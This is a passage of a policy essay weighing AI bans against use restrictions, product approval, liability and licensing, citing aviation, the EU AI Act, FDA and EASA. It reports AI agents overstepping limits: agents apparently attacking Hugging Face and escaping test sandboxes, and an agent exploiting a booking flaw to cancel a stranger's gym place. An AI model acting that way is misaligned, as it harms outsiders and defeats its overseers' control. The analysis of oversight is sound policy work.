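Boiler explosions on American riverboats killed hundreds of people. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find the cause. Its experimenters disproved a popular theory that overheated boilers turned steam into explosive hydrogen, and showed that steadily rising pressure was enough to burst a boiler. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required inspections, pressure tests and licences for engineers. Even so, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people.

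Engineers solved this problem with knowledge of pressure, metal and corrosion, much of which they got by experiment. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but it is little help in predicting when an iron plate will give way. So the history supports using a machine under inspection before anyone has a full theory of it, but many people died before the problem was solved.

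A boiler is also easier to inspect than a neural network. An inspector can fill it with cold water at well above its working pressure, and if it holds, it will almost certainly hold at the lower pressure. Neural networks have no equivalent of pressure, so one that passes a hard medical exam may still fail on an easy question with odd wording.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool, made by the software company Epic, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. The example shows that relying on measured results can mislead people, but a ban on neural networks would have left the tool on the market because it used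 a form of regression, an old statistical method.

### Safety as an engineering problem

Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google's AI research group Google Brain, thinks AI is at the stage where aviation once was. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he says people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but learned to control them pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He sees the attack on Hugging Face as a set of such engineering problems. He calls warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", and in 2023 he told a US Senate forum that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction over a century, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

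Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, makes a similar argument. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". In Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he says companies should hold back products they aren't sure of, and that this needs no new laws. By September 2026, he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

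Aviation is a good precedent for Ng but a poor one for Huang, because airliners became safe through law as well as engineering. Regulators certify each design, and investigators independent of the manufacturer study the wreckage. This method also depends on society surviving each failure long enough to learn from it. Society can survive the failures of tumour detectors, and it survived the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument is that it would not survive the failure of a superintelligence. Ng has to reply that no such system is coming or that it would give plenty of warning, and aviation can't confirm either prediction.

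Ng also says that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall, and that the people directing an AI should answer for what it does. This seems a sound rule for liability, and it would stop companies from blaming a rogue agent. But the hammer comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent that picks a target nobody mentioned.

Each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Like Dekeyser, Ng says that talk of danger attracts investors, and he adds that companies also want publicity and rules against free models that would undercut theirs. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that AI companies were trying to manufacture a crisis because nothing else protected them from competitors. Ng has a financial interest of his own, since he founded a company that teaches people to build neural networks, and Huang has a far larger one. *Would halt chip supply to buyers who develop unsafe AI* (King,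 2026) describes Nvidia as the dominant supplier of the chips used for AI, and *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) reports that, at the same summit, Huang urged safety testing and forecast that chip sales would double.

Huang has also said that he would stop selling to a developer of unsafe AI, after talking to them first, and Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing time for safety research in Britain. None of these interests shows who is right about the risk, so it helps more to look for people who argue against their own interests or disagree with their usual allies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for decades and favours neurosymbolic systems, but he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) says that AI is already doing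 harm and that fantasies about the end of the world have made the situation worse.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the most careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have to change how they work before they get much from it. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives institutions time to adapt, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

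*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) proposes resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as an alternative to keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone. It explains that keeping a capability from everyone relies on a single chokepoint, which could be broken by one discovery that makes models cheaper to train. Resilience spreads the defences out. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to buy materials, get equipment and acquire practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, which helps whether the buyer learned the recipe from a chatbot or a textbook.

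Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is software security. Programs that search for security holes outperformed people years ago, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of full access to their own systems, so software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions caused some harm. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds took down some of the biggest shopping sites, and now schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

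They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This weakens their case, because a country that rejects a ban in favour of resilience may end up with neither. A government can also do both.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to another gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for gradual change, which is that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Its author nevertheless thinks that their policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to show that people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and reject the prospect of a sudden leap. Readers who accept those premises will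 see no point in a halt, but resilience doesn't address the main fear of those who reject them. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### The harm a ban could do

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, now argues that people will also die if superintelligence is delayed. He points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

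His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

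(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would drop to 33%.

Few people propose waiting forever, so Bostrom's models of timing are more useful. With each year of delay, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying from something else before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk of the launch by more than that. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points, and the best delay under his formula is about nine years. If the risk starts at 20%, the first year removes only 2 points, and the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% but falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting helps so little that the best choice in the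 model is to launch at once. Many readers will think this last result suggests that the model is missing something.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts people not yet born. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He tentatively advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, when researchers would have the actual system to study.

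The acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. In Bostrom's models, the best launch date is likewise earlier for the old and sick than for the young and healthy.

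He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would shift it into the military, with less public scrutiny, and a global system strict enough to enforce the ban might tend towards totalitarianism. If chips kept improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive once the ban ended. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI won't be the last powerful technology with both good and bad uses, so emergency powers could become permanent. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which now protects online banking.

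Concentrated power is also a danger without a ban. A few companies already control the most capable models, and if superintelligence is possible, whoever builds it first could gain more power than any inspectorate would have. Bostrom's list shows that a badly designed ban could do harm, but it doesn't show how likely each failure is.

### A break-even sum

A simple inequality puts these arguments together. A ban pays if

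fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss in the catastrophe > benefits forgone

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a country bans a tumour detector for ten years, and the detector would have saved 200 lives a year, or 2,000 in total. The worst plausible disaster is a shared error that kills 5,000 patients before anyone notices, and the ban removes a 1% chance of it. Now suppose the whole world bans frontier agents for ten years, and 10 million people die because medicines are delayed. The worst plausible disaster is now human extinction, and the ban lowers its probability by 5 percentage points. The last row of the table has the same invented benefits for the agents, but the risk is Ng's estimate, and the ban is assumed to remove all of it.

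| System | Fall in probability | Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented | Lives lost to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Frontier agent | 5 in 100 | 8 billion | 400 million | 10 million |
| Frontier agent, Ng's estimate | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 | 10 million |

Banning the detector is a clear mistake, because the ban would have to cut the chance of disaster by 40 percentage points to break even. Banning the agent would break even with a cut of only 0.125 percentage points, or one chance in 800, because the possible loss is so large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who agrees with him and thinks that a ban would remove half of that risk should want one. Someone who agrees with Ng should not want a ban, even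 if they share the same values and the same estimate of the benefits.

More generous assumptions about the benefits change this less than one might expect. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die over ten years. Even if the banned agents would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year ban would break even if it lowered the risk by just under 8 percentage points. Bostrom's 97% is so much higher because he compares launching superintelligence with never having it, and counts the centuries of extra life that people would miss.

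The inequality depends on how much a ban lowers the probability, but people often argue as if it depended on the probability itself. Someone who thinks that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone should still oppose a ban that only moves the work to a secret laboratory and leaves the chance at 20%. If the laboratory were less careful, the ban would both raise the risk and lose the benefits.

### The exemption for narrow systems

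Supporters of a halt reply that the bans they propose target smarter-than-human AI and would not affect tumour detectors. This is a good answer to anyone who cites MASAI, AlphaFold, AIFS or Waymo against them, since each involves systems that do one kind of job. But those results are evidence against banning neural networks as a method, and against a law that followed Boiten's standard without his exceptions.

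The benefits of general-purpose models are harder to measure, and the early evidence was modest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for so little of their working time that it raised labour productivity by less than one percent. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what people would lose from a ban now. But it does show that good results from narrow systems can't be used as evidence about general ones.

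The exemption doesn't resolve Bostrom's objection, because the cures he hopes for come from superintelligence itself. It doesn't fully protect narrow systems either. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better AI algorithms, and developers of narrow systems use that research. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, a technique that became widely known through work on machine translation. A ban could allow today's AlphaFold to keep running but prevent the discoveries that would have led to its successor.

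## Restricting uses and approving products

A law that restricts uses would allow the research behind AlphaFold's successor. Developers could train any network, but they could not sell it for some purposes, and for others they would first have to show that it works. The European Union has the broadest law of this kind. Regulators in medicine and aviation have approved products before sale for much longer, and they have had to decide what evidence to accept from a manufacturer that can't explain how its product reaches its answers.

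### Banned practices in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Since February 2025, for example, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict from personality alone that a person will commit a crime, or to build a face-recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

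The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds bans from 2 December 2026 on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A user breaks these bans only by trying to make such material. A seller can break them without intending anyone to make it, if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters. Developing the technical capability remains legal.

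Bans on particular uses leave a gap when a system does something forbidden without being asked, and the rule for sellers partly fills it. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents, banning the sale of any agent that foreseeably breaks into other people's computers unless the seller has safeguards that reliably stop it. Article 5 contains no such ban yet.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company trains a neural network on employers' past hiring decisions and sells it to rank job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a similar tool and abandoned it. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

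The seller's duties depend on what the tool does. If it also analysed video interviews to infer whether applicants were nervous, Article 5 would ban that part, because the article forbids inferring emotions at work and the European Commission counts recruitment as work. If the tool only put every CV into the same layout, the seller would have few duties. Ranking people falls between these two cases, in the tier the Act calls high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields in this tier, along with education, migration and access to essential services.

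The seller of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, examine the training data for bias and keep technical records. The system must log its own operation and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the seller must state in the instructions. It must also cope with errors and with people who try to trick it. The employer needs someone to oversee the system who understands its limits and can overrule it or switch it off. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

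None of this requires a readable design. The seller has to help employers interpret the rankings, but nobody has to trace a ranking back through the weights. The Act also sets no minimum level of accuracy or maximum level of bias, and leaves the details to technical standards.

New York City has a more specific rule. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly independent audit of their automated hiring tools. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 12% of women and 20% of men, the ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. This would have exposed a problem like Amazon's without anyone opening the network, though the ratio alone doesn't show whether the rejected women were as well qualified. Enforcement has been poor. Wright and colleagues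 (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The AI Act doesn't require an outside audit of the CV tool. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only ones in its tier that may need one. Sellers of the other systems in the tier check their own work and sign a declaration.

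Where the law requires inspectors, they must show competence in the technology concerned. The European Union has drawn up separate codes for symbolic AI, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and newer technologies, including agents. So the way a system is built affects who may inspect it, but not whether it is legal.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties that apply to the CV tool were due to start in August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It said it did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

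Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If the seller lawfully sells one copy of the CV tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives the seller of a flawed tool a reason not to redesign it.

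Because of the delay, hardly anyone has yet had to meet the Act's duties, so the Act is weak evidence for either side in the argument about neural networks. Those duties may be a good alternative to banning AI systems by the method they use.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. A manufacturer has to state what its device is for and which patients it suits, and provide evidence that it works for those patients. The evidence can come from the device's results, and the FDA doesn't require an explanation of what each weight in a neural network does.

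IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the better examples of product approval. In 2018 it became the first device that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Before the trial, its makers set targets of detecting at least 85% of patients with the disease and clearing at least 82.5% of those without it. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ordinary clinics, and the device detected 87% and cleared 91%.

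Retraining is harder to regulate because the old test results don't guarantee how the new version will perform. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

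For example, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour detector every three months if the new version clearly detects more than 85% of the tumours in a set of test scans. A version that finds 440 out of 500 tumours scores 88%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it just passes. One that finds 176 out of 200 also scores 88%, but its margin is about 4.5 points, so it fails. A version could also pass by luck. If the company tried 20 versions that each had a true detection rate of exactly 85%, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 40%. A good plan therefore limits how often the company can try, and keeps the test scans out of the training data.

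The FDA still doesn't give companies open-ended permission to change their products. A company that wants to make changes outside its plan has to apply again, and it can't use a plan to turn a tumour detector into a general medical chatbot.

The FDA clears many devices on much weaker evidence than it had for IDx-DR. Manufacturers can often show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale instead of running a new trial. Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found that 126 had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. Some products, such as Epic's sepsis tool, have reached hospitals without any FDA review. Regulators will have to close these gaps if approval is to replace a ban.

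### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a harder problem, because testing alone can't show that an airliner's software is reliable enough. It has therefore looked for evidence in how engineers build a network. It has published guidance in stages, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI.

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but they can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights in this way. EASA's substitute, which it calls learning assurance, traces the requirements to the training data and then covers the network's training, testing and installation.

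Suppose a network has to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers first list the conditions in which it will be used. If they distinguish five kinds of weather, four times of day, three runway surfaces and ten distances, there are 600 combinations, and they can check whether any of them has no pictures. They train the network and test it on pictures it hasn't seen. They test it again on the aircraft's computer, where a different chip or coarser rounding could change its answers. In flight, a monitor checks for conditions outside the list.

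Boiten said that coverage has no useful meaning for a neural network. EASA's method restores a kind of coverage, but of the conditions of use rather than the program. It can't cover a condition nobody thought to list, such as a newly surfaced road beside the airport that looks like a runway from above.

EASA's guidance so far covers networks that assist people or share work with them under supervision. It does not cover more autonomous systems or networks that keep learning in flight. The normal limits on catastrophic failures still apply, so engineers may have to add a separate system to catch the network's errors. The European Union has kept aviation under aviation regulators, but they must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules.

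The FDA and EASA have both found ways to accept systems whose internal workings nobody can read, but they do so most readily when the network stays fixed, or changes within set limits, and has a clearly described task, which general-purpose agents lack.

### Gary Marcus's recall and boycott

The Business Times' *The Web isn't ready for millions of rule-bending bots* describes an Australian who asked his agent, OpenClaw, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled someone else's place. Booking a gym class isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and hardly anyone would have thought to classify it as one.

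On 10 October, after news of another incident at Anthropic, Marcus posted *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market, now* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that companies should remove these agents until they can be fixed, "just like a car with defective brakes", and urged the US government to impose a temporary recall.

He had made the same demand in September in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), which took its figure from an Axios report. Most of those incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. It is also hard to judge how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they carried out.

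Earlier that month, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he had called on the public to stop using generative AI because he had lost faith that the government would act. He argues that the models are too unreliable for the power people are giving them, and that this could lead to catastrophes such as the destruction of critical infrastructure. He doesn't share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of extinction, and he opposes a permanent ban. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China.

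Marcus partly blames the method. He contrasts language models, whose output depends on chance, with older, deterministic AI, and says that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But many search and recommendation engines have used neural networks for years. A developer can also remove most of the chance from a language model by making it always choose the most likely next word, and the model will then repeat the same mistakes. A better explanation for search engines' good record is that they return a list and stop. This supports restricting what agents can do, but is a poor argument against neural networks as such.

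The comparison with brakes also has a weak point. Engineers know what working brakes do, the law sets a standard for them, and a garage can replace a faulty set. But there is no agreed standard for a safe general-purpose agent, and Marcus himself says the industry has no real way to make language models reliable, so a temporary recall could last for years.

In an interview for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus made a milder proposal that would supply part of the missing standard. He wants AI companies to follow evolving best practices, as financial firms do. They would have to monitor their agents and make sure their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to keep a system off the internet, actually work.

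A company can also repair part of an agent without understanding its network. The language model only produces text, and a conventional program reads it and carries out the action. Engineers can make that program refuse any website not on a list, or wait for a person to approve each payment. These limits would make the agent safer but less useful, since people buy agents largely to avoid approving every step.

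By 24 November, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), Marcus was asking companies to withdraw internet-connected agents voluntarily, and the government to step in if they refused. He also regretted that the US still has no independent scientific panels to review AI in the way the FDA reviews medicines. Such a panel could test an agent that books trains on three named websites and spends no more than £200. For an agent that can go anywhere online, the panel would have to choose what to test, and a pass would be little evidence of how the agent behaves in untested situations.

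### Drawing the line at full autonomy

In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face proposed a different limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides AI systems into five levels according to how much the model controls. The table applies these levels to a travel assistant.

| Level | What the model controls | Travel assistant |
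|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises an itinerary |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends a message to bookings or refunds |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Searches for flights to Oslo on 3 May |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Compares flights, checks a calendar and books |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Writes a program to get round a booking site's limits |

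At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can block dangerous ones, such as sending data to strangers. Agents that write and run their own code can create functions their developers never considered. Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy because a freer agent can help with more tasks, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. The researchers found no clear benefit that would justify the highest level, and they support semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

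They cite as a warning a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The fault was in ordinary computer hardware, so the example supports keeping people in control of any dangerous machine.

Mitchell and colleagues' limit on full autonomy is hard to apply to programming agents, which routinely write and run code. They define full autonomy as doing this "beyond predefined constraints". If any newly written code counts as beyond those constraints, the rule would forbid most programming agents, but if a sandbox counts as a constraint, it would permit the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped. A workable rule would have to specify how strong the sandbox must be and who checks it.

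The two proposals also apply at different times. Marcus's recall would remove agents that companies already sell, whereas Mitchell and colleagues don't want anyone to develop fully autonomous ones.

### Who could order a recall

In the EU, product safety authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system, and recalling software can simply mean disabling it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It would usually handle an agent that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, while a Dutch regulator would handle a Dutch start-up's agent built on the same model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took days.

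American agencies can order recalls of cars and medical devices, but none has clear authority to recall general-purpose AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair practices. In 2023 it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, but Rite Aid had stopped using its system more than three years earlier. Quickly recalling every company's agents would probably require a new law or a president willing to test the limits of existing laws.

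Once someone has the authority to order a recall, recalling a hosted agent is easier than recalling a car, because the company can switch it off for every customer at once. Software on people's own machines is harder to recall. Writing for UnHerd in February, Marcus warned against OpenClaw, which users install themselves and give access to their passwords and files, though he expected agents to eventually become one of humanity's great time-savers. Many copies of OpenClaw rely on a hosted model, so the company that runs the model could cut them off. But a user can replace the hosted model with an open-weight one that no company can switch off remotely.

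For open-weight models, a regulator could order websites to remove the weights and forbid businesses to use them. This would stop most commercial use and make new copies harder to find, but it wouldn't delete copies people already had. In its new bans on sexual images, the European Union accepts that what a seller can reasonably do about misuse depends partly on how it released the system, citing open-source releases as an example. That is fair to developers, but it means they may have to do the least about misuse of the systems that are hardest to recall.

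### Liability for defective software

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has approved its product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

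This is hard to show for a system that nobody can explain, so the directive helps the claimant. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. If a network missed a patient's tumour, for example, the patient would not have to explain how the network works. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but this is harder if it doesn't know how its product works, so the directive puts companies that sell opaque systems at a disadvantage.

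Opacity may sometimes help the company too. In most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It might be able to prove this for a rare failure that no known method could have found, but would struggle to do so for a high error rate that ordinary tests would have revealed.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI causes. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination alone, so an applicant the CV tool rejected unfairly would have to rely on other laws. The person who lost a place in the gym class couldn't claim under it either. Only individuals can claim, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, although a company that builds such software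 into its own product is liable for the result.

Very large disasters are the hardest to deter in this way. Suppose a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year, and a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth €1 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is €100,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if an insurer would take the risk. No payment would help after human extinction, which is the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

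### Harm before a product is on sale

The main objection to all these rules is that they start too late. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* points out that OpenAI was still training or testing the agents involved in the attack. Recalling every agent on the market would therefore not have stopped them.

The AI Act has the same gap. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that wording seems meant for planned trials, and it is unclear whether it includes a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the real internet. This gap may matter most to people who fear superintelligence, since a system able to escape its developer's control might do so before anyone tried to sell it.

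Defenders of use rules can reply that other laws still apply inside a laboratory. Marcus suggests that the agent incidents may have been illegal under American hacking law. But that law mostly punishes intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence lawsuit might stand a better chance, though it would come after the harm. Social Europe argues that the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, and that responsibility lies with whoever sets the goals and limits.

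Product approval can start before a product is sold. In the US, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before it tries a risky new device on patients, and a prototype aircraft needs official permission before its first flight. Regulators control these tests because the tests can hurt people. Testing an AI agent that is good at breaking into computers can also hurt outsiders, so lawmakers could require a regulator to approve the test's sandbox and monitoring before it begins. The regulator would then have to inspect the company's laboratory as well as its product, before the company had anything to sell.

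## Licensing, auditing and slowing frontier developers

Lawmakers have passed or proposed several sets of rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If these companies needed a licence to operate, regulators could inspect them before they had anything to sell. The strictest proposals would keep a model off the market until its developer had proved certain things about it, while the laws passed so far mostly require a safety plan and honest reports. In 2026 the developers themselves began to argue for slowing down.

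### Russell's licence and red lines

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the US Senate that governments should license AI providers and register their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs. He didn't think this had to be onerous, since by his count about 50,000 restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits. He also wanted a new federal agency with the power to write its own rules, because AI was changing too fast for Congress to keep up.

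A licensed developer would have to show, before release, that its system would not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. If the system crossed one, the developer would have to withdraw it at once. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* that Russell also wanted to fine the developer 10% of its annual revenue. Every developer would need a working way to shut down a system and all its copies.

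Russell later extended this to open-source models. Each copy would have to register itself and include code that lets a regulator switch it off. This extension looks unworkable because people who download a model can edit the software that runs it, and Russell notes that they can easily remove its other safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended licences and audits for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with the burden of proof on the developer. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* records a senator describing a framework that would license companies doing high-risk AI development. Congress has not passed either proposal.

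### A standard nobody can meet

No one can currently prove mathematically that a frontier model will never break into a computer, so a rule requiring such a proof would amount to a ban on releasing these models. The rule would fall mainly on neural networks, although it would not mention them. A readable program might pass, and so might a network constrained by a short program that engineers can check, such as one that stops a warehouse robot.

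A regulator could accept test results instead. If the limit were one break-in per 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 test tasks without a break-in, by the rule for clean test runs. That is easy to arrange. But a product that carried out 10 million tasks a day could break into as many as 1,000 computers a day and still be within the limit. The tests would also have to resemble real use.

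The tolerable failure rate should depend on the harm. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online question-and-answer session, Russell thinks people might accept a system that impersonates a human once a month. He suggests a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million per year for human extinction. Evidence that a system meets a limit that low would have to come from its design, as with airliners, because testing could never supply it.

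Russell says the companies argue that because they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, there should be none. He answers that nobody would accept this argument from the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines or aeroplanes. He told the Senate that the provider must show that its system meets the criteria, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He accepts, then, that his standard might keep products off the market.

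Russell argues persuasively that the developer should carry the burden of proof, since the developer knows most about the system and makes the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. But his precedents don't support requiring proof that harm will never happen. The FDA allowed IDx-DR even though it missed some patients with eye disease, and aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate rather than requiring zero failures.

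Russell concedes that nobody knows how to write a criterion that excludes only systems that could threaten humanity. He also calls his red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety. A regulator who applied them strictly could therefore block a harmless homework chatbot because its maker couldn't prove it would never cross one, and approve a dangerous system that passed.

Still, unlike an outright ban, a standard that no one can yet meet stops applying to any developer who finds a way to meet it, without a new law or vote, so companies have a reason to pay for the research. Russell expects his rules to have this effect. The public would lose little if the research took two years, but about as much as under a ban if it took 40.

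### What the laws require

The laws governments have passed are much milder. None of those described here requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical records, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act identifies models that pose "systemic risk" mainly by a compute threshold. Makers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This can happen before training ends, so the Commission can learn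 of a model earlier than it would under rules that cover only finished products.

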